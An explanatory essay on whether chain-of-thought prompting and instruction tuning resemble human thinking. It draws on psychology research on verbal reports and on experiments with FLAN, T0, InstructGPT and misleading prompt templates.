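# Chain-of-thought prompting and instruction tuning as borrowings from human cognition: where they help and where they fail

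## The two methods and what it would mean to borrow them from human thought

Chain-of-thought prompting and instruction tuning are two methods for getting better results from a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write intermediate steps before its answer. Instruction tuning trains the model on many tasks described in ordinary words, so that it can then do a new task from a description alone. Both methods date from the early 2020s. The first can be compared to a pupil working out a sum on paper, and the second to a new employee doing a job after hearing what it is. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) count both methods among the advances that came from drawing on studies of human behaviour. Whether that is right, and how much would follow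 if it were, depends on how a language model produces text and on what "drawing on" people means.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}$, it computes the probability $p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability goes to "Paris" and thousands of other tokens share the rest. A separate rule then picks one token. The rule may always take the most probable token or draw one at random according to the probabilities. The program adds the chosen token to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, so a reply of 500 tokens takes 500 runs. Because of the random draw, the same model can give two different replies to the same question. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language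 models*, warns against confusing any one reply with the whole range of replies that the model makes probable.

The standard model is a neural network with a fixed number of layers, all of which are used in every run. Numbers representing the tokens pass through the layers in order, and the probabilities come out at the end. Longer texts need more arithmetic, since each layer combines information from all the earlier tokens, but the number of layers stays the same. So the network cannot use more layers for a hard token, such as the first digit of the answer to a long multiplication, than for an easy one, such as the word after "Once upon a".

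A model can write intermediate steps before it answers. Each token it writes becomes input for every later pass through the network, so it can use any intermediate result it has written down. A model that has to answer immediately has only one pass to find the first token of its answer, while 200 tokens of working give it 200 more passes and a record of intermediate results to use. This is the basic reason to expect that written steps could matter to a language model, and it doesn't depend on any comparison with human thought. It also leaves open whether any benefit comes from the extra passes or from the content of the tokens.

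### Training and prompting

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Formally, they lower the average of $-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$, which is zero when the model gives the true next token a probability of 1 and grows as that probability falls. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given an exam question, it may write an answer, but it may also write a second exam question, since in real documents one question often follows another.

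Prompting means choosing the input so that the likely continuation is the one the user wants. A few-shot prompt contains exemplars, which are solved examples, such as three questions with their answers, followed by a new question for the model to answer. A zero-shot prompt states the task without exemplars. Neither changes the model's weights, so Huang and Chang (2022) argue in *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* that prompting can bring out a model's abilities or make better use of them but cannot improve them.

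Fine-tuning changes the weights. Developers continue training a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of texts that show the output they want. Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but gives the model no texts to imitate. The model writes replies, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more probable. The scores may come from human preferences between replies or from an automatic check of the final answer. Lin argues that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alter the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a thin layer over an untouched core.

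### What the two methods do

Huang and Chang reproduce a simple example of chain-of-thought prompting. Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans with 3 balls in each. How many does he have now? An ordinary exemplar would give this question and then the answer, 11, while a chain-of-thought exemplar puts the working in between: Roger began with 5 balls, two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 plus 6 is 11. When a new question follows such exemplars, the model will likely write out its working before answering. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google introduced this form in 2022, and within months other researchers got models to write out steps without exemplars by adding "Let's think step by step".

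The usual baseline is direct answering, in which the model answers a question $q$ without written steps, drawing its answer $a$ from $p(a \mid q)$. With a chain of thought, the model first draws the steps $s$ from $p(s \mid q)$ and then draws $a$ from $p(a \mid q, s)$. In this notation, the answer may depend on the steps, but not necessarily in the way a reader would suppose. It might depend on their meaning, on their length, on one number in the middle, or hardly at all.

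Instruction tuning is a form of fine-tuning in which the training set consists of instructions paired with good responses. The instructions ask the model, for example, to translate a sentence into German, say whether a review is favourable, or summarise an article in two lines. They are varied because developers want the model to handle kinds of instructions that were absent from the training set, as the first instruction-tuned models of 2021 were meant to. The approach has since become routine, and Lin notes that most models inside commercial products are fine-tuned variants rather than raw base models.

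Chain-of-thought prompting changes the input and instruction tuning changes the weights, but in practice the two have increasingly merged. "Let's think step by step" is itself an instruction, and a model trained on instructions responds to it differently. Since 2024 developers have sold reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before every answer without being asked. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the usual recipe. After pretraining, instruction tuning and training on human preferences, the model is given many problems and writes intermediate text and an answer for each. A program checks the answer, and training then makes sequences that end in right answers more probable and sequences that end in wrong ones less probable. Because the check typically covers only the answer, steps that led to a right answer also become more probable, whether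 or not they made sense.

### Faithful steps and plausible steps

A chain of thought reads like an account of how the model got its answer, but it may not be one. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) define faithfulness as the degree to which a model's written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. Plausibility is how convincing the steps look to a reader. Readers can judge plausibility from the text alone, but they can't establish faithfulness that way because it depends on how the text relates to the computation.

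A school example shows the difference between a plausible explanation and a faithful one. Suppose a pupil copies the answer to 17 × 24 from a neighbour and then writes a tidy long multiplication above it, ending in 408. Every line is correct and plausible, but the working isn't faithful, because the pupil didn't get 408 that way. Another pupil works out the answer in a private scrawl that no teacher could follow, which is faithful but not plausible. Faithful working can also be incorrect, as when a pupil carries the wrong digit and writes it down.

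### Three claims in the word "borrowed"

The claim that these two methods borrow from human thought can mean three things. It may be about origin, meaning that the inventors got the idea from observing people or from research on them. It may be about behaviour, meaning that a model using the method gives answers similar to people's, makes similar errors, or writes steps like the ones a person would write. Or it may be about mechanism, meaning that the model produces its answer by the same internal process as a person.

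The claim about origin is historical, and we can check it by reading the early papers to see what they cite and whether the comparison with people suggested the method or only helped to explain it afterwards. A computer scientist who remembers having to show their working at school can draw on that habit without drawing on psychology. Ibrahim and Cheng make the more ambitious claim that the insights came from cognitive science and psychology. Even if they are right, we would learn little from that about how the models work. Neural networks got their name and their first inspiration from the brain, but Mitchell (2021) points out in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that the differences between the two are vast.

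Richardson and colleagues take up an older distinction, from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, between matching behaviour and matching mechanism. Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent when they compute the same function, so that the same inputs give the same outputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. For example, one person might find 17 × 24 by long multiplication, while another works out 17 × 25, which is 425, and subtracts 17. Both get 408, so they are weakly equivalent on this problem, and no one could tell from their answers alone that they used different methods.

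*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) makes the same point with clocks. If two clocks show the same time and we open one and find that it is digital, we still don't know how the other works. Similarly, even if a model that worked as people do would behave as they do, we can't conclude from a model's humanlike behaviour that it works as people do, because other mechanisms could have produced the same behaviour. Yet according to Guest and Martin's *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023), inferences from performance to mechanism are common in the cognitive, computational and neural sciences.

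Pretraining trains a language model to predict human text, which includes many worked solutions. A model that does this well will write text that looks like worked solutions, whatever its inner workings are. Similarity between its behaviour and ours is therefore weak evidence of a similar mechanism.

So evidence for one of the three claims is not evidence for the others, and each needs its own test. Testing origin requires documents, testing behaviour requires comparing outputs, and testing mechanism requires some way to examine the process itself. However, strong equivalence includes weak equivalence. A clear difference in behaviour therefore does count against a shared mechanism, so failures can be more informative than successes.

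Richardson and colleagues think Pylyshyn's standard for saying that two systems use the same mechanism is too strict for comparing brains with computers. They rename it "hard equivalence" and keep the word "strong" for an intermediate grade, in which two systems share features of process, such as trial and revision or changing course when the material resists, even if each realises those features in its own way. This seems reasonable, but it makes a claim of sameness easier to satisfy, so anyone who says that a model "reasons as we do" ought to say which grade they mean. With chains of thought, it is hard to establish even the more modest claim that the answer comes about through the intermediate results on the page, as it does for someone who actually works through a long multiplication.

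When a reasoning model writes "aha" in its chain of thought, the word is evidence only about the model's behaviour. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the reasoning model R1, drew attention to an "aha moment" in which R1 wrote an exclamation of that kind, as if it had suddenly seen something. A person who says "aha" is usually reporting a change that has just taken place. Kambhampati and colleagues object that R1 has no such internal state to report, and that its next pass will differ from the previous one only by the one added token. They are right about the input, but the pass that made "aha" a probable next token must have computed something about the text before it. Their argument about the single token does not settle whether that computation is at all like noticing a mistake, which is a question about the network's internals.

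### McDermott's warning about names

The habit of sliding from one claim to another is much older than language models. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then took the names as descriptions of what the parts did. He called such names wishful mnemonics. In the passage that Mitchell quotes, he wrote that a researcher who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", and may mislead a lot of people, especially the researcher. He proposed calling the loop "G0034" to see whether anyone would still believe that it implements some part of understanding. Paine (2009), in a blog post with the same title as the paper, explains that McDermott, who worked in the field, thought a mixture of hacker culture and the need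 to explore weird ideas had crippled its self-discipline.

Mitchell extends the warning to the term "machine learning" and to tests with names like "reading comprehension", which may measure something much narrower than their names suggest. In 2026 Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* applied it to reasoning models, chains of thought and "thinking tokens". The renaming exercise works well on all of these terms. If we call a chain of thought "the text between the question and the answer", as Kambhampati and colleagues more or less do when they speak of intermediate tokens, it becomes obvious that someone still has to show that the text functions as thinking. Likewise, calling instruction tuning "further training on pairs of texts" makes it obvious that someone still has to show that the model understands what it is being told to do.

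A natural defence of these words is that everybody knows they are shorthand, and researchers often say so. Wei and colleagues, in a passage that Huang and Chang quote, wrote that a chain of thought emulates the thought processes of human reasoners but that this leaves open whether the network is actually reasoning. They claimed a likeness in behaviour but not in mechanism. Huang and Chang use "reasoning" in their title and attach a similar caution to their use of the word in a footnote. Mitchell doubts that such cautions are enough, because shorthand misleads the public and can shape how experts think about their own systems without their noticing. Ibrahim and Cheng criticise human-centred thinking in this field but still regard it as a productive source of ideas, and they want other approaches alongside it.

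McDermott's "until proven innocent" leaves room for both views. A wishful name can turn out to be accurate, but it is an untested hypothesis when it enters the vocabulary, and whoever chose it bears the burden of proof. Even "faithfulness", a term that critics of chains of thought use freely, assumes that the steps are a report of how the model reaches its answer. If the steps help produce the answer without describing how it comes about, as a knot in a handkerchief helps someone remember an errand, that assumption is wrong.

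## What psychology had found about thinking in words and following instructions

Anyone who says that a language model works through a problem "as we do" assumes some view of how people solve problems. Psychologists have offered several views, which don't all agree. Some found that words help people think, while others found that people give fluent but wrong explanations of their own behaviour.

### Speech as a tool

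Young children talk to themselves while they play. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget took this for a sign of immaturity that fades as children learn to hold real conversations. His Soviet contemporary Lev Vygotsky thought it helped them with what they were doing. In *Thought and Language* (1934), Vygotsky reported that children talked to themselves almost twice as much when a task was made harder, for instance by leaving out a pencil they needed for a drawing. This increase fits his explanation better than Piaget's.

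Vygotsky held that this speech never disappears. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner describes how children first speak aloud, then mutter, and finally talk to themselves silently, which is inner speech. He gives the example of tying shoelaces, where a rhyme about rabbit ears helps a child remember the order of the movements and attend to the right part of the lace. Vygotsky also thought that inner speech was heavily abbreviated, since people needn't tell themselves what they are thinking about. If so, a transcript of it would look little like the full sentences of a chain of thought.

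Some of the better evidence comes from interfering with speech. In a 1999 experiment cited by Buckner, adults who had to repeat sentences while finding their bearings became worse at combining geometric information, such as the shape of a room, with other information, such as the colour of a wall. Other studies found that private speech peaks earlier in children who score well on intelligence tests, but those children may differ in many other ways. The interference experiment avoids that problem, although repeating sentences may use up attention that the task needs.

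### Reasons that people give afterwards

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, used speech as evidence about thinking. For *Human Problem Solving* (1972), they had people say whatever went through their minds while they worked on logic proofs and puzzles. They then wrote programs meant to match a person's intermediate steps as well as the answer, which made this borrowing in a strict sense. The method depended on people being able to report their own thinking.

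In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often can't identify the causes of their own judgments. In one experiment, presented to shoppers as a consumer survey, 52 people judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered when the interviewers asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident, after failing to influence shoppers with the smell of the garments.

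In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to steer their later answers. For example, "Ocean–moon" was meant to make "Tide" more likely when the experimenters asked for the name of a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of students who gave the expected word rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all of them could still recall the pairs, but almost none mentioned a pair as a reason for their answer. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

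This result is weaker than the stockings result. If 10% say "Tide" without the cue, about half of those who said it after the cue would have said it anyway, and their mother's detergent may have been the reason. Nisbett and Wilson concede that people in their experiments may often have been right to think some other factor mattered more.

To explain the results, they propose that people asked for a reason judge what would plausibly cause such a choice, without looking inward at all, and are right when the true cause happens to be a plausible one. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by giving women a job application and varying five facts about the applicant, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. The women rated the applicant and said how each fact had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed how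 such facts would affect a rating.

For ratings of intelligence, the correlation with the real effects of the facts was 0.94 for the readers' reports and 0.98 for the outsiders' guesses. For ratings of how much the readers liked the applicant, the readers' correlation was −0.31, and the outsiders' was similar. Each figure rests on only five facts, so the exact values mean little. But the readers' reports and the outsiders' guesses agreed closely on every rating, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even a correct report is no evidence of self-knowledge unless it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. This demanding standard could also be applied to a chain of thought.

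*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) disputes this. It calls Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and argues that their data can't withstand an analysis of demand characteristics, the cues from which people in an experiment infer what is expected of them. Nisbett and Wilson admit that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Embarrassment could explain those denials, but it could explain why the shoppers hadn't mentioned position earlier only if they knew it had swayed them and hid it, which seems unlikely.

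### Reports made during the task

The most influential reply came from Simon and his colleague Anders Ericsson. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) distinguishes between saying what is in your mind during a task and explaining yourself afterwards. In their model, people can report what they are attending to, which is held in a short-term memory of perhaps four items. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head will at some point hold 315, the product of 7 and 45, and can say so. But they can't say how they know that 3 plus 4 is 7, because the answer comes to mind without any steps they could report. Practice makes more steps automatic in this way, so an expert may have less to report than a beginner.

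If the model is right, thinking aloud shouldn't change the course of people's thinking, though it may slow them down when they have to put something visual into words. Ericsson and Simon compare seven people who thought aloud while working on logic proofs for Newell and Simon with 64 who had worked on the same two problems in silence elsewhere. Both groups explored much the same paths and found the proofs about as often. In an experiment on telling letter patterns apart, 40 people who thought aloud solved as many problems as 20 who didn't, but took about 50% longer. But in Ericsson's own study of a sliding-tile puzzle, people who talked made more moves on the first few problems than those who stayed silent, perhaps because they planned less.

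What people say during a task can also predict what they do next. Dulany and O'Connell had people state a rule before sorting each card, and their sorting matched the stated rule on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

Ericsson and Simon argue that the experimenters in Nisbett and Wilson's review mostly asked people about things they had no memory of. Someone in one experimental group can't remember why they behaved differently from people in another group, because they never made that comparison. Asking people "why" also encourages them to theorize. Ericsson and Simon add that too much time had often passed before the question, but this is less convincing for the stocking experiment, since the shoppers gave their reasons as soon as they had chosen. It seems more likely that the shoppers never thought of position as a reason and so had nothing to remember.

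The two sides also read an older experiment differently. In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even under persistent questioning. Some had first seen a useless hint, and all of them credited it instead. Nisbett and Wilson read these reports as guesses about causes. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step remembered the hint, while those who forgot it had experienced the solution as arriving all at once.

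The disagreement is narrower than it looks, and concerns how much of people's thinking leaves something to report. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and can describe intermediate results, while Ericsson and Simon accept that people asked to explain themselves often make up a theory. Even a good report made during the task may be incomplete. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that such a record is reliable only for "what it positively contains".

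### Fast and slow thinking

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. According to dual-process theory, System 1 produces the answer of 10 cents quickly and without effort, and System 2, which is slow and needs working memory, may check it. Daniel Kahneman made these names famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), but the research is older. In 1983 Jonathan Evans and colleagues asked people whether conclusions followed logically from what they had read. People accepted 71% of the invalid conclusions they found believable and only 10% of those they found unbelievable.

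Critics doubt that there are two systems. David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in 2018 that mental processes that are fast aren't always effortless, unconscious and unintentional too. Typing, for example, is intentional but takes a skilled typist little effort. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) had people answer problems like the bat and ball under time pressure while remembering a pattern, and then again at their own pace. Many who were right the second time had already been right the first time. People may therefore often use slow thinking to justify an answer they already have.

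Nor does putting thoughts into words always help people, and on some tasks it makes them worse.

### Learning from examples, reasons and rules

Solved examples can teach better than practice. John Sweller and Graham Cooper (1985) had some algebra students study worked solutions while others solved the same kinds of problem themselves. Those who had studied solutions then solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors. This advantage, called the worked-example effect, disappeared on problems with a different structure. Sweller thought the examples helped because searching for a solution takes up mental capacity that a beginner needs for learning the method.

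How students read the examples matters too. Michelene Chi and colleagues (1989) recorded students as they studied worked examples in mechanics. Those who later did best had noticed more often when they didn't understand, and had explained to themselves the reasons for more of the steps, a pattern known as the self-explanation effect. The study was small and compared students who already differed, so it couldn't show that explaining caused the success. In 1994 Chi and colleagues prompted pupils to explain a text on blood circulation line by line, and these pupils learned more than others who read it twice.

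An earlier experiment by Gagné and Smith, which Ericsson and Simon review, used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between pegs. People who had to give a reason for every move later did much better on a harder version with six disks. In a follow-up, people who gave their reasons silently did as well as those who spoke, so the benefit seems to have come from finding the reasons rather than saying them aloud. Ericsson and Simon can explain this because asking people for reasons, unlike asking them to think aloud, makes them attend to things they would otherwise have ignored.

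People can also learn a new task from instructions without seeing examples. Around 2010, Michael Cole and colleagues studied what they call rapid instructed task learning. A typical instruction told people to judge whether the answer to "Is it sweet?" was the same for two words, and to respond with a particular finger. Four decision rules, four properties and four fingers gave 64 possible tasks, most of them new to the participant. People usually managed a new task straight away, but they already knew what was sweet and how to press a button, so only the combination was new.

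### What the comparisons predict

If language models resemble people in these respects, we should see the following:

- If written steps work as inner speech, removing them should hurt most on problems where one step depends on another, and hardly at all on simple recall. Irrelevant words should be no substitute.
- If a chain of thought is like thinking aloud, it should contain intermediate results that the model really uses, so that changing one of them changes the answer.
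- If it is more like an explanation given afterwards, a cue that moves the answer but would make a poor reason should go unmentioned. The reasons on the page should be ones that an outsider could have guessed from the question.
- Dual-process theory suggests that direct answers will fall for tempting mistakes, and that written steps will help most where the first idea is wrong.
- Exemplars with working should help more than exemplars with answers alone, chiefly on new problems of the same structure. Asking for reasons, or training on them, should help with less similar problems too.
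- A model that follows instructions as people do should manage a new combination of familiar operations at the first attempt. If the instruction changes, so should what the model does.

Some of these predictions could come true for reasons unrelated to human thought. For example, extra passes through the network would also help most on problems with many steps, so the sharper test of inner speech is whether irrelevant words help as much as relevant ones.

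Chain-of-thought prompting is also a poor fit for Ericsson and Simon's account of thinking aloud. They expect talking not to affect how well people do, whereas people prompt models for steps because the steps change the results. The difference may arise because a person can silently hold an intermediate result such as 315 in mind and keep working, but a model that answers directly has only one pass.

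### How AI researchers and philosophers have used them

Reviews have often claimed that these methods resemble human thinking without testing the claim. *When Brain-inspired AI Meets AGI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a survey of AI that draws on the brain, discusses both chain-of-thought prompting and instruction tuning. Its section on reasoning cites a comparison of neuron numbers across mammals but no experiment on how people reason. It describes a method that splits problems into easier parts as highly consistent with how humans solve complex problems. It introduces instruction tuning by saying that the brain gives "targeted feedback for the current task rather than speaking nonsense". None of this shows that either method came from brain research.

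Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) go further in *Putting on the Thinking Hats* and say that the ultimate goal of training models on chains of thought is to make them reason like humans. They sort the training methods by the Six Thinking Hats, in which each coloured hat stands for a way of thinking, such as creativity or criticism. By their own description, the scheme was designed to help people and teams think in a structured way. Because it is advice about how to think, a model's fit with it doesn't show that the model thinks as people do. The fit is also loose in places, as with the yellow hat, which stands for optimism but covers models that skip steps when their confidence is high.

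Some researchers test whether models reason like people. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same task and found that longer reasoning improved the models' use of evidence more than their choice of what evidence to gather.

Buckner more cautiously suggests using a language model as the inner speech of a larger system, where it would label things, make plans and keep other components on track. He doesn't think the model alone is a good candidate for a mind, since it lacks lasting memories and stable goals. A chatbot may reply angrily to an insult, but once the insult is deleted from the prompt, the chatbot retains nothing of it. In Google's Inner Monologue robot, a language model receives descriptions of the scene and reports of success or failure, all in English, and proposes the next action. After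 a hint that a block had been too heavy to lift, it proposed finding a lighter one.

Another of Buckner's examples is Tree of Thoughts, a program that has a language model write several possible next steps, scores them and searches among them. In a game where players combine four numbers to make 24, it succeeded 74% of the time, against 7.3% for GPT-4 alone. Buckner notes that its designers compare it to System 2. But its search methods come from classical AI, in the tradition of Newell and Simon, so it may draw on psychology but takes little from Vygotsky.

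Vygotsky thought speech mattered because years of it reshape a child's other abilities. The Inner Monologue robot used ready-made components with little further training, so its language coordinated abilities it already had. Buckner's third example, a program by Cédric Colas and colleagues, is closer to Vygotsky's account. It uses a language model to generate goals in a simulated kitchen and then learns to achieve them, so language affects what the program becomes able to do.

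## Instruction tuning: origins, gains and what models take from instructions, 2021 to 2026

Michael Cole's volunteers could usually do a new task as soon as they had read what it was, but a base model, which only continues text, often can't. In September 2021, a team at Google tried to close this gap with a model named FLAN. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a pretrained model on dozens of tasks described in ordinary words, then tested it on kinds of task missing from the fine-tuning. Jason Wei, the first-named author, also introduced chain-of-thought prompting a few months later.

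Their motive was practical, and they did not base their case for the method on how people learn. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, did much worse on many tasks without exemplars in its prompt. A model that needed only a description of the task would reach a broader audience.

### How FLAN works

Wei and colleagues sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation or reading comprehension. For each dataset they wrote ten templates, which are fixed wordings with a gap for the example. A template might change the input of a translation item from "The dog runs." to "Please translate this sentence to French: 'The dog runs.'" and leave the output, "Le chien court.", unchanged. Up to three templates per dataset reversed the task, for instance by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a review was favourable.

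In its usual form, instruction tuning then adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is an instruction, including any text to work on, and $y_i$ is the response. This is the pretraining objective with one change, which is that the model gets credit only for predicting the response. FLAN has 137 billion parameters, and tuning it took less than 2% as many steps as pretraining it.

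Wei and colleagues tested FLAN more strictly than usual. To test it on natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, they trained a version without any inference datasets. They also left out paraphrase datasets, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is a similar skill. Each version was therefore tested only on kinds of task it had not seen during instruction tuning. The model could still have seen similar tasks in pretraining, since web pages contain many translations and quizzes, but when they checked the pretraining text for test examples, they found no sign that overlap had much effect on the results.

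### What tuning added

When neither model was given exemplars, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and on 10 of them it also beat GPT-3 with exemplars. But GPT-3 is a different model, so comparing FLAN with the same model before tuning is more informative about the effect of tuning.

On French-to-English translation, the untuned model scored 7.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations that runs from 0 to 100, while FLAN averaged 35.5. With five exemplars in its prompt, the untuned model scored 34.7. It could already translate about as well as FLAN, and tuning mostly replaced the exemplars as a way of getting it to do so. On one hard inference dataset, however, tuning produced a gain that exemplars had not. Guessing gets 33% on that dataset, the untuned model scored about 39% with or without exemplars, and FLAN scored 48%.

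Instruction tuning didn't help on every task or at every model size. FLAN beat its untuned version on only three of seven tasks that involve finishing a sentence or paragraph. Wei and colleagues point out that an instruction is largely redundant when the task is the same as in pretraining. They also tuned five models with between 422 million and 137 billion parameters, and tuning made those with 8 billion or fewer worse at unseen tasks. They suggest that the training tasks used up the smaller models' capacity. Other researchers got gains from much smaller models with other data, so 8 billion is not a general threshold.

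In the experiment most relevant to the comparison with people, Wei and colleagues removed the instructions from training. They trained one version of the model on bare inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs." and "Le chien court." For another, they put the names of the task and dataset in front of each input. Both versions did substantially worse than FLAN on unseen tasks. The first result is hard to interpret because that model was tested with instructions but trained without them. But Wei and colleagues tested the second model with labels and, separately, with instructions, and it did worse than FLAN both times. So training on many tasks was not enough to match FLAN, and the wording of the training inputs made a difference.

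### Instructions written for people

An earlier project centred on the comparison with people. In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) observed that crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, can take on a new task after reading its instructions and a few examples. They asked whether a model given the same instructions could do so too. Their dataset, Natural Instructions, reuses guidelines that researchers had written for crowdworkers, divided into 61 tasks. Its instructions include a definition, things to avoid, and good and bad examples with explanations, whereas FLAN's are typically a single sentence.

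Mishra and colleagues trained BART, a model with only 140 million parameters, on 49 of the tasks and tested it on the other 12. They scored its output from 0 to 100 by overlap with reference answers. It scored 32 with full instructions and 13 without any. More training tasks helped only the model that had instructions, as we'd expect if it learned something general about using them. Still, models trained separately on each task averaged 66. People who followed the instructions got more than 96% right, although that figure isn't on the same scale.

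Which part of the instructions helped most also depended on the task. For classification tasks, adding a definition to a one-sentence prompt raised the score from 7 to 50, while adding good examples raised it only to 14. For writing questions, examples helped more than the definition. People's ratings of how useful each part was broadly matched these results, except for bad examples. People found these helpful as a warning about common mistakes, but the models did better without them. GPT-3's score rose from 24 to 44 when Mishra and colleagues removed the bad examples from its prompt. Perhaps the model treated them as examples to follow.

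A month after FLAN, a large collaboration released T0, an 11-billion-parameter model (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*). The researchers collected prompts from 36 contributors and asked that each one be understandable to a fluent English speaker with no experience of the task. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 unseen datasets, though GPT-3 was about 16 times larger. The researchers held out natural language inference as a test partly because most people can do it without any training. They declined to say why prompts help. Other researchers had by then begun to challenge the leading explanation, that models learn to understand prompts as instructions.

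OpenAI trained InstructGPT on requests that users had typed, rather than on the academic datasets used for FLAN and T0. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had people compare the model's outputs and used their preferences as the reward in reinforcement learning. People judged InstructGPT's outputs more appropriate than GPT-3's, and InstructGPT followed explicit constraints in an instruction more reliably. A constraint such as a length limit is a good test of whether a model uses what an instruction says, because the model can't infer the limit from the topic of the request.

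### Instructions that mislead

*Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026) proposes that instruction tuning is a machine analogue of human instruction following. It credits strong results on unseen tasks to the model "simply" understanding the instruction. High scores can't establish that the model understood it. A better test is to change the instruction and see whether the answers change as a person's would.

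Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, ran this test on natural language inference. They wrote more than 30 templates to go with each pair of sentences. Some described the task properly, for example by asking whether the second sentence follows from the first. Misleading ones asked whether the first sentence was sports news, or whether the second paraphrased it. Others put an irrelevant remark between the two sentences, such as a warning that stock gets too strong if bonito flakes boil for long. A last group added no words.

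Models learned just as fast from templates with irrelevant remarks as from those with proper instructions, whether they had 235 million parameters or 175 billion. This would be surprising if they used the templates as instructions. Every model did better with proper instructions than with at least one kind of misleading template, but which kind differed from model to model. Models did much worse with templates that had no added words than with the rest.

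These results are weaker evidence than they may seem, because in most of the experiments the models also got between 4 and 256 solved examples, which reveal the task regardless of the template. A person who had seen 32 solved examples might also ignore an irrelevant remark about fish stock. T0 is a better test because it could do the task without examples. A 3-billion-parameter version did about as well with misleading templates as with proper ones. T0++, an 11-billion-parameter version tuned on more datasets, was the only model whose accuracy differed significantly between all the kinds of template. Even so, Webson and Pavlick thought it did too well with wrong instructions.

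They had also assumed, without testing it, that people would do badly with irrelevant instructions. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* They collected 597 responses from online workers, discarded those of 93 people who had answered suspiciously fast, and gave the same items to four instruction-tuned models. Each person saw only one test item, followed by control questions, so nobody could work out the task from earlier items.

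For the misleading condition, they chose items on which following the instruction and judging inference give opposite answers. In one, a passage explains that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe. The question is whether the passage shares many words with the sentence "A female rabbit is called a buck". Someone who follows the instruction should say yes, because it does, while someone who judges whether the sentence follows from the passage should say no.

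When given irrelevant remarks, people behaved much like the models and mostly fell back on judging whether the second sentence followed from the first. When the remark was a complaint about the grammar of Middle English, people scored 79% on inference, and the models scored between 67% and 83%. The most striking result of the 2021 experiments therefore does not distinguish models from people.

People and models do differ when the instructions are misleading. People generally did what the instruction said. T0++ and Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model from Google, often still judged whether one sentence followed from the other, and GPT-3.5 did so to a lesser extent. GPT-4 was closer to people overall, but unevenly. When the instruction asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question, while GPT-4 judged inference every time. Flan-T5 was trained on inference tasks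 during tuning, which may explain its errors. T0++ was not, so it must have acquired the tendency some other way. Little is known about how OpenAI trained GPT-4, so we can't tell whether its size, its data or its training on human feedback brought it closer to people.

### Stripped and wrong instructions in training

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, altered the instructions during training instead. They trained a model of 770 million parameters on a larger successor to Natural Instructions, with 756 training tasks and 119 test tasks. In one experiment, they reduced the task definitions to a list of permitted answers for classification tasks and removed them entirely for tasks that call for free text. This model did almost as well on new tasks as one trained on the full definitions.

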